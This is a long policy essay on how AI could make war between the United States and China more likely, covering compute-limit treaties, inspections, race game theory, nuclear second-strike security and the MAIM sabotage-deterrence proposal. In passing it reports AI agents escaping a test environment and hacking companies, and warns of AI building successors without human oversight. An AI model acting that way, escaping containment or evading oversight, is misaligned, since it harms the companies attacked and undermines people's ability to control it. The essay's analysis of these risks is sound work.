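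AI inspections could make preventive war less or more likely. They would remove a reason for it if they showed that a rival's programme was smaller than its enemies feared. But they might also frighten a state that was falling behind, as Delaney warns, and they would show it which buildings to attack. A data centre cannot move, and an inspector would know where its power and cooling were most vulnerable. The same information would help a state that wanted to threaten sabotage. Inspections would therefore be safest if they began while neither country had a large lead and accompanied an agreement that prevented either from gaining one.

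### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The two governments may not need perfect inspections. Katzke and Futerman argue that both would prefer mutual restraint to a race for superintelligence, and would race mainly out of fear that the other was racing. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a race between them is worth 1, racing alone is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is complying. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If it were worth more than 10, only the prospect of getting caught would restrain a country that was certain its rival was complying. The case for imperfect inspections therefore depends on leaders believing that even the winner of a race would be in danger.

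Coe and Vaynman suggest that an impartial inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. Each government would have to believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated the inspectors, and the Iraqi case gives them reason to doubt it. China's government is more secretive than America's, so it would probably give up more by opening its sites. American companies would worry about their trade secrets. A change of leadership could alter these judgements. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty within a country can make arms control possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. The Soviet Union accepted inspections only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

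A first agreement could be more modest, like the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal may be impossible without such gaps. The United States and China could similarly open their largest civilian data centres to chip counts, cameras and gate checks, and leave out military bases. This could work for a limit of 10²⁶ operations, because satellites would probably notice a new 130-megawatt data centre on a base, but not for a limit of 10²⁴, because 1,000 chips could fit inside an existing building.

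## Agreed limits on the most advanced AI

The United States and China could agree to stop building more powerful AI until they know how to control it. This would address the main cause of preventive war, because a state has little reason to attack a rival that is not about to become much stronger through AI. Neither government has proposed such a deal, although leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating limits in public by late 2026.

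The most detailed plan is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction if people lose control of superintelligence. They wrote the draft mainly to prevent that outcome and treat a lower risk of war as a further benefit.

### What the draft treaty would limit

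The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
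| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ |

The draft sets the ceiling low to leave a margin in case training methods improve. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. Companies could keep running such models but could not develop them much further.

Countries would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored data centres. They would then update a register of those chips every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

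The draft also restricts research, because a limit on operations would achieve little if researchers learned to build more capable AI with fewer operations. Governments would restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

### Who would run it

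An Executive Council would govern the treaty by consensus, with only the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under it would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose new thresholds. In an emergency the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council could amend the treaty without their consent.

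These rules leave a serious gap because a surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it, and the inspected state has no vote. The United States and China would also do their own verification, which might uncover what a blocked inspection would have found. Still, a refusal would alarm the other side even if the site held only ordinary military secrets, as happened with Iraq.

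### Violators, non-members and countries that leave

If the Council agreed that a country had broken the treaty, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Because the Council acts by consensus, it could hardly rule against one of its own members.

Non-members normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent computing power in monitored data centres. Members could usually buy chips from one another, which gives countries a reason to join. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States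 and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

As a last resort, the draft would let any member sabotage a forbidden project by hacking, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The attacker would need credible evidence, but not the Council's permission. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto any finding against itself.

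### How limits could remove the motive for preventive war

In the four-period example of a commitment problem, state B attacks because A's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose a new AI system would cause the jump, and a treaty stops A from building it. A's chance stays at 0.5, so B can expect 200 from an equal split and only 190 from war. A treaty that only slowed A's rise to steps of 0.1 would also remove B's reason to attack.

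The treaty would also have to leave time to respond to cheating. A country that openly broke the rules with 100,000 H100 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, assuming the fast, low-precision arithmetic that Scher and colleagues use in their estimates. A rival that believed this would bring a decisive lead might attack at the first suspicion of cheating. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because chips have many safe uses, but they would let the Council cap chip production.

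The danger could return when the treaty ended. Once researchers knew how to control superintelligence, each country would again fear that the other would build it first. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the limits might be a single development project under global monitoring. The two countries would need to agree on who controlled the project before lifting the limits, because afterwards neither could rely on the other's promise to share.

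### When two rivals would choose to slow down

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) used game theory to work out when restraint can last. In their basic model, two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI carefully or race. Exactly one develops AGI first. They have equal chances if they make the same choice, but a country that races alone is more likely to be first. If either races, both suffer a shared harm, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI.

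Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that races alone has a 75% chance of coming first. The table shows what a country can expect from each choice.

| Shared cost of racing | Country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hold back | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Race | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Race | 50 | 30 |

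With a shared cost of 10, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would fail because each side would gain by breaking it.

With a shared loss of 30, a country that races alone gets 50, less than the 60 it gets if both hold back. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is a race, because a country that holds back while its rival races gets only 10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains that both prefer the stag, so they will hunt it if each is sure the other will too. Katzke and Futerman see the race to superintelligence similarly and call it a trust dilemma.

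In general, mutual restraint is stable if the shared cost is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*), where *F* is the value of coming first, *S* is the value of coming second, and *x* is the chance that a careful country beats one that races. Here the threshold is 0.25 × 80 = 20. A country should hold back only if the chance that its rival is also holding back is greater than this threshold divided by the shared cost. That means more than two in three if the cost is 30, but only one in five if it is 100. The more both countries fear losing control of AI, the less reliable their inspections need to be.

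Fear of being dominated by a rival makes a race harder to prevent. If the gap between first and second place doubled to 160, the threshold would rise to 40, and a shared cost of 30 would no longer prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman answer that if superintelligence were powerful enough to give one state a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would also be extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war and of losing control of the AI.

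Abraham and colleagues also modelled a longer contest, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries profit from ordinary AI until it does. With a shared cost of 10, racing alone brings an extra 10 when AGI arrives. To offset this gain, careful development must earn about 1.1 more per round than racing alone if the chance of arrival is 10% a round, and 10 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer. Threatening to race permanently if the rival cheats can help, but only if cheating is visible.

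The model assumes that both countries have the same view of the danger, but Washington and Beijing may not. It also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the shared cost, and Abraham and colleagues note that changing this assumption would change the game. For example, if one racer imposed a cost of 30 and two imposed 60, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a harsher game, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. By contrast, repeated play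 can help cooperation in the other study, so the results depend heavily on how each game is set up. In both studies, fear of a shared disaster can make cooperation possible.

### Whether Washington and Beijing are afraid enough

Many people who build AI already have this fear. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

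OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no company had made AI safe enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which quotes his post, reports that the break-ins led OpenAI to pause part of its work on new models. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI also joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog.

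The two governments have gone much less far. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough to stop, and their talks since then have been about dialogue and alerts, without any public offer to slow down. The draft treaty therefore comes with a possible route that begins with easier steps:

1. The two leaders declare some uses of AI off limits, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids.
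2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and give notice of very large training runs.
3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. They put the full treaty into effect with other countries.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Countries build it once they have solved those problems.

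The alert channel agreed in September 2026 belongs to the second step, although the two countries have not completed the first. Notifying each other of large training runs would be a natural next measure, because it would reveal little about how a model works and would help each side judge how fast the other is moving.

The full treaty would largely replace American restrictions on selling AI chips to China with monitored trade, giving China something it has long wanted, though Washington could still veto sales of chipmaking machines. The United States would give up its lead, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if America paused alone. Both governments would have to accept foreign inspectors with a veto over medium-sized training runs on their territory. They would also need an arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most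 AI chips but which China does not recognise as a state. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through a special agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### What a limit should measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more flexible limit. AI companies would agree how far their models may exceed human ability, and would raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI had earlier called for leading companies to share safety principles, and had asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI neared the ability to improve itself.

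Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower score. Perplexity would reflect improvements that come from better methods, unlike a count of operations.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work together on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For instance, a company could train a model to predict badly during the test. He also warned that the measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. That can make a model better at writing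 software or hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want some form of restraint but disagree about what to measure. Rival governments would find it harder to agree, because the choice of measure affects who has to slow down first. A limit on operations would probably constrain the United States before China, which has fewer advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but chose operations because inspectors can estimate them before training begins. Governments could combine the two, using operations to decide which projects need permission and a range of tests to decide whether a finished model may go further.

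### Lost benefits and secret projects

A halt would deprive people of the benefits that better models might have brought, and investors would lose money on data centres. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that even a 10% risk of extinction justifies these losses. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed people at every task. Most respondents put the risk lower, so a long halt would be harder for them to justify.

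Critics also worry that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and control chips. Scher and colleagues reply that a race could be worse for freedom, because it might leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues are unsure how hard a secret site with 1,000 H100 chips would be to find, though sales records and whistleblowers would help. By their figures, such a site could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A small secret project is therefore dangerous mainly if its researchers find much more efficient methods. If methods kept improving at recent rates, runs too small to need approval under the draft could match today's runs of 10²⁴ within a few years. A single invention can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number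 of operations needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about seven.

The treaty therefore depends heavily on its research restrictions, which may be the hardest part to enforce. Such restrictions have a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

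### When enforcement could start a war

A treaty meant to prevent war could cause one if a member bombed a data centre. Members would promise under the draft not to retaliate, but a government under attack would have little reason to keep that promise, particularly if it believed the evidence against it was false. Countries outside the treaty would not have made the promise. Such evidence can be wrong, as it was in Iraq, and the attacker would again be the first to judge it under the draft.

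Scher and colleagues point to earlier attacks on weapons programmes, including the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike China and Russia, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The strikes also did not prevent a larger conflict, since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran eight months later.

Their best reply is that states may threaten such attacks with or without a treaty. The draft would at least require them to try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time was short. An attacker would also have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. These rules would be most useful against a small country or a private group, if the United States and China agreed on the facts. They would offer little protection if one of the two suspected the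 other. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Whether delay will make limits impossible

Barnett, a co-author of the draft, argues that governments could lose the ability to impose limits if they wait. Chips are spreading to more countries, and developers are learning to train models across distant sites. Societies are coming to depend on AI, and the companies that sell it are gaining political influence. A war between the United States and China would make an agreement even harder, because each might see better AI as a way to win.

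The most serious problem would be a dangerous model that already existed. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A country that deleted its copies could not prove to a rival that none remained. Inspectors would then have to monitor what models were doing on even small groups of chips, which is far more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

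The draft allows people to keep running existing models because, in 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much, but that may have changed. Axios reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and that the company had warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Writing code is only part of research, so the figure does not prove that models can now speed up research much. But a treaty signed now would probably need stricter rules on the use of existing models than the draft contains.

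Waiting would have some advantages. Leaders would know more about the danger, and chips that can report their use without inspectors on site might be ready in two to five years, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. But the evidence most likely to persuade leaders, such as an AI that escapes control or rapidly improves itself, might appear only after limits became unenforceable.

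Barnett therefore recommends that governments prepare for limits before deciding whether to impose them. They could record where chips are, require location-tracking in new ones, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. The United States and China could each start doing this at home without signing a treaty or slowing their AI programmes.

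## Keeping nuclear retaliation secure against AI-aided attack

Agreed limits on AI would prevent sudden shifts in power. Governments can also make such shifts less dangerous by ensuring that no advance in AI lets one side destroy the other's nuclear forces. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons could survive an attack to retaliate with devastating effect. The United States and China both appear to have one, and AI is unlikely to take it from either soon. But even the fear of losing it may lead a government to act rashly in a crisis, and that fear is partly why China is already expanding its forces.

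### Why secure retaliation discourages war

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion.

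Secure retaliation also weakens the motive for preventive war. If B, the declining state in the four-period example, could always destroy A's cities, A could not safely use its new strength to take what B values most, and B would have less to fear from waiting. Smaller conflicts remain possible. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

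States have mainly protected their missiles by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press (2017) argued that accurate weapons and better remote sensing had already made both methods less effective. AI could weaken them further.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To eliminate a rival's submarines, an attacker must locate every one at sea and destroy them all within minutes. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a system in which radar satellites look for the wakes of moving submarines and lasers search the top 200 metres of the ocean. The lasers need clear weather, and underwater drones would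 have to follow each submarine after the satellites had found it.

The defender can jam the attacker's sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in home waters, where its own forces can protect them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, told 80,000 Hours that American forces tracked Soviet submarines quite well for parts of the Cold War, though never well enough to disarm the Soviet Union. The Soviet submarines were easier to track because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

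Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges. An attacker has to find all of them at about the same time, deep inside enemy territory. AI could search satellite images much faster than human analysts and narrow the area that the attacker would need to bombard. But MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* shows that simple changes in how crews operate can keep these missiles safe today. *Hide and Seek*, a thesis on space-based radar, found that many countermeasures were cheap or already available. Crews can cover roads with netting, move when satellites cannot see them, and send out decoy trucks. War on the Rocks suggested that AI could improve the decoys too, for example by designing scenes that image-recognition systems cannot interpret.

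Even a very good attack is likely to miss something. Suppose a country has 100 hidden missiles, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The attacker would need a success rate of 99.3% against each missile to have an even chance of destroying all 100, and 99.99% to have a 99% chance.

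### Disabling the command network

That calculation assumes the missiles fail independently, but they may all rely on the same command network for the order to launch. Suppose the attacker also has a 20% chance of disabling that network, so that none of the surviving missiles can launch. The average number launched falls only from five to four, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6% to about 20%.

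| Defender's forces | Average number of missiles launched | Chance that none launches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles, command network certain to work | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 missiles, 20% chance of losing the network | 4 | 20.5% |
| 200 missiles, 20% chance of losing the network | 8 | 20.0% |
| 100 missiles, two separate networks, each with a 20% chance of failure | 4.8 | 4.6% |

Doubling the number of missiles barely reduces the chance of no retaliation, while adding a second network cuts it by more than three-quarters. But if both networks run the same software, a single flaw could disable both.

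A shared defect, such as a faulty silo lid, can also make missiles useless even if an attacker never finds them. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that American intelligence found in early 2024 that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring, Kristensen's team saw covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs.

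*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a delay of even minutes or hours in the network would give an attacker time to hunt for the remaining missiles, so it would no longer need to hit everything at once. AI makes cyberattack the most plausible way to cause such a delay. Pimpale doubts that hackers could take over a warning system, but thinks AI could find flaws that let them confuse it or slow it down.

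A cyberattack on a nuclear command network would also be difficult. Hackers would probably need access to the network long before the attack, and the defender might discover them and conclude that war was imminent. They could not test their malware on the real network and would know little about it from outside. The American network has more than 150 systems, including aircraft that can serve as command posts, and some countries' bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the government.

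### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence must detect a launch, separate warheads from decoys and hit each warhead in under 30 minutes. AI could help with tracking and might lead to cheaper interceptors. But it would need data from a rival's missile tests to learn to recognise decoys, and the rival could falsify that data. The rival can also send more missiles and decoys than the interceptors can handle, or use weapons that change course. In 2021 China tested one that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world before descending towards its target.

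No defence can yet stop a full attack by a major nuclear power, but one that could not stop 100 missiles might stop five. Suppose a defence intercepts 80% of the missiles that reach it. If a rival launched 100, about 20 would get through. But if a first strike had an independent 95% chance of destroying each missile before launch, the chance that none would get through is about 37% with the defence, compared with 0.6% without it. A rival may therefore see even an imperfect missile defence as preparation for a first strike.

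### Whether AI could end mutual deterrence

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would change the basic situation. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it on the real target, so a leader would have to risk losing whole cities by relying on a simulation. The defender can also use methods that no amount of intelligence can defeat, such as choosing a submarine's route by flipping coins. Even if missile defence became perfect, a state could still smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances.

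Pimpale thinks the danger is real because cost is what has prevented disarming strikes so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such AI, the advantage would shift to the side building interceptors. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

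This argument's numbers are weaker than its logic. A tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which only matches the cost of the missile. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration account for about 50% to 70% of spending. Eliminating those costs would make rockets two or three times cheaper. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts, where Pimpale also expects savings but more of the work is physical.

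The two sides disagree most about time. Fearon assumes that a threatened state will notice the danger and respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that nuclear weapons would give a threatened state time, but argues that only a state with advanced AI of its own could use it well. It concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry, but is less confident about Russia. Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not notice some advances. Thousands of new satellites would be obvious, but a government could hide a sudden, large improvement in how well it analyses the intelligence it already has. Rendall and colleagues add that people may be no better at judging what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent than gorillas would be at working out how humans might defeat them.

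For the United States and China, Fearon's argument is the stronger one as long as AI advances gradually and neither country gains a large lead. It is much weaker if one country's AI improves within months, before the other can build decoys or new command links.

Analysts also disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Most academics think a handful is enough, because no political gain is worth losing several cities. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI made it possible to destroy 90% of a rival's weapons, deterrence would weaken little on the academic view but a great deal on the damage-limitation view. Chinese planners have to allow for the possibility that an American president holds the latter view.

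### Why fear alone is dangerous

A leader who expects 60 of 100 missiles to survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real, but one who expects only five to survive may feel pressure to launch early for fear of losing the other 95. This pressure exists even if the fear is mistaken, and it can grow if each side thinks the other might launch early, because each then has more reason to launch first. Fearon considers a crisis of this kind more likely than a planned disarming strike.

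Frightened governments may also take precautions that make accidents more likely, such as letting junior officers launch without orders from the capital or driving mobile missiles faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

China may be moving towards launching on warning, before enemy missiles land. According to a December 2025 Pentagon report summarised by Erickson (2025), China can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and raise an alert within three or four minutes. A year earlier, China had launched several long-range missiles in quick succession. Kristensen and colleagues caution that China may only want the option of launching quickly in a crisis. They believe it still stores nearly all its warheads away from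 the missiles, which makes a hasty launch less likely. Fear of a disarming strike would give Beijing a reason to stop storing them separately.

### Dispersal and decoys

China is already dispersing its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it had about 620 warheads in July 2026 and was building 350 new silos, 320 of them in three desert fields and spaced about three kilometres apart. The Pentagon thinks more than 100 of these contain missiles, but commercial satellite images have not confirmed this. The empty silos are useful as decoys because an attacker that could not tell which were full would have to strike all 320, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026.

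American planners see the silos that provide this protection as a growing threat. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Center for Global Security Research, 2026) found that China's secrecy had led some US officials to assume the worst, including that China had given up its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to deploy more strategic weapons. Decoys threaten a rival less than real missiles do, but they work only if the rival cannot tell them from real ones, which makes any later limit on missiles harder to check.

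China could reduce another danger by separating its nuclear missiles from its conventional ones. Its DF-26, which can reach Guam, can carry either kind of warhead. In a war over Taiwan, American forces trying to protect their bases might attack DF-26 launchers and accidentally destroy part of China's nuclear force.

### Hardened command systems

Separate command links offer the best protection against one failure disabling every link. Each government can install them without threatening anyone or needing the other's agreement. The links should use different software and frequencies, and some should have no connection to outside networks. AI could help by finding flaws in them before an enemy does.

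China may need to secure its nuclear retaliation against AI-aided attack more than the United States does. Only its top military body, the Central Military Commission, can order a launch, and crews would first have to bring most warheads out of storage. These arrangements guard against accidents and disobedient officers, but they also mean an attacker would have fewer links to cut to block retaliation. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that China listed command and control among the things it was improving in a November 2025 policy paper. The United States is modernising its own network, which is the subject of *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026). Both countries should be careful about adding the same AI model to many parts of a network, since one hidden weakness could then affect them all.

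### A pledge not to hack nuclear command

The two countries could also promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Sisson (2021) recommended international agreements against physical and cyber attacks on these systems, including their satellites. Such a pledge would complement the existing ones on human control of launch decisions, since a leader cannot control launches through a network that hackers have disabled.

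Nobody could reliably verify a pledge not to sabotage another country's nuclear systems. Malware planted for spying can look just like malware planted for sabotage, and a government that found any would suspect sabotage. A useful pledge would therefore have to ban all intrusion, but neither country would readily give up spying on the other's nuclear forces. Some of the military satellites and radio links that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones, so an enemy would want to disrupt them in a war.

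Washington still has a strong reason to keep out of Chinese command systems. The Pentagon believes that Beijing might consider using nuclear weapons if a non-nuclear attack threatened its nuclear forces or its ability to command them. If Beijing mistook American spying on those systems for such an attack, the spying could set off a nuclear war. The American and Chinese presidents could therefore each require their personal approval for any intrusion into the other country's command systems, whether or not the other promised to do the same.

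### Limits on missile defence

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly so that neither would need ever more missiles to be sure of retaliating. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and now plans a much larger system called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. In its November paper, China accuses the United States of deliberately "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense".

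The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a missile defense system meeting the president's goals for Golden Dome would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the CBO report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. CBO adds that the strategic consequences would depend on how capable a rival believed the system to be. China could therefore respond with hundreds of extra warheads even if the system worked badly.

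A limit on orbiting interceptors would be easier to verify than a pledge about hacking, because a useful system needs many satellites. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600. Defense One (2026) reports that leaving out the interceptors would also cut the cost to $448 billion. The limit could still allow ground-based defences against a small attack.

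Pimpale doubts that a country with a lead in AI would accept limits that mainly help its rival. China would have to offer something in return, such as a cap on loaded silos or a promise not to deploy the weapon it tested in 2021. Neither government seems ready to negotiate. The Pentagon sees no interest in Beijing in arms control, and Kimball says the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons. But Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, has told Congress that the interceptors designed to hit missiles just after launch will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. If Washington is likely to drop them anyway, it would do better to trade them for Chinese limits first.

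## Deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

Secure nuclear forces would help a country survive a rival's leap in AI. A country could also try to prevent the leap by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Three Americans proposed this in March 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They were probably right that a government afraid for its survival would spy on a rival's AI project and try to disrupt it. It is less likely that such threats would keep the peace, because neither side could be sure when the other had gone too far, and an attack meant to prevent domination could start a war.

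### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argued that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. If the rival controlled the system, it could dominate every other country, and if it lost control, the system might endanger them all. Promises would not reassure other states. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) gave the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful use.

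They expect the leap to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the work of AI research and designs its own successors. Suppose two countries are three months apart and the leader's AI starts doing ten years of research in one. By the time the follower can do the same, three months later, the leader will be ahead by what used to be two and a half years of research.

A threatened state could respond in steps:

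1. Its spies find out what the project is doing and where it is weak.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, at the risk of a wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary and that a determined government would struggle to protect itself. Building a very large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and a rival could attack during construction.

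Several measures are meant to keep the threats from escalating. Rivals would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and use inspections to show that ordinary AI services posed no danger. They would also try to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that looked like preparing a bid for dominance.

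### Prediction and advice

The three proposers presented MAIM as a fact of international politics, writing that it "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers. They did not call for an attack on any existing project, but they recommended ways to keep AI projects open to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the proposers meant to predict MAIM or promote it. The proposers seem to have meant to do both. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues for MAIM and says Washington must make clear to rivals that such projects would provoke retaliation.

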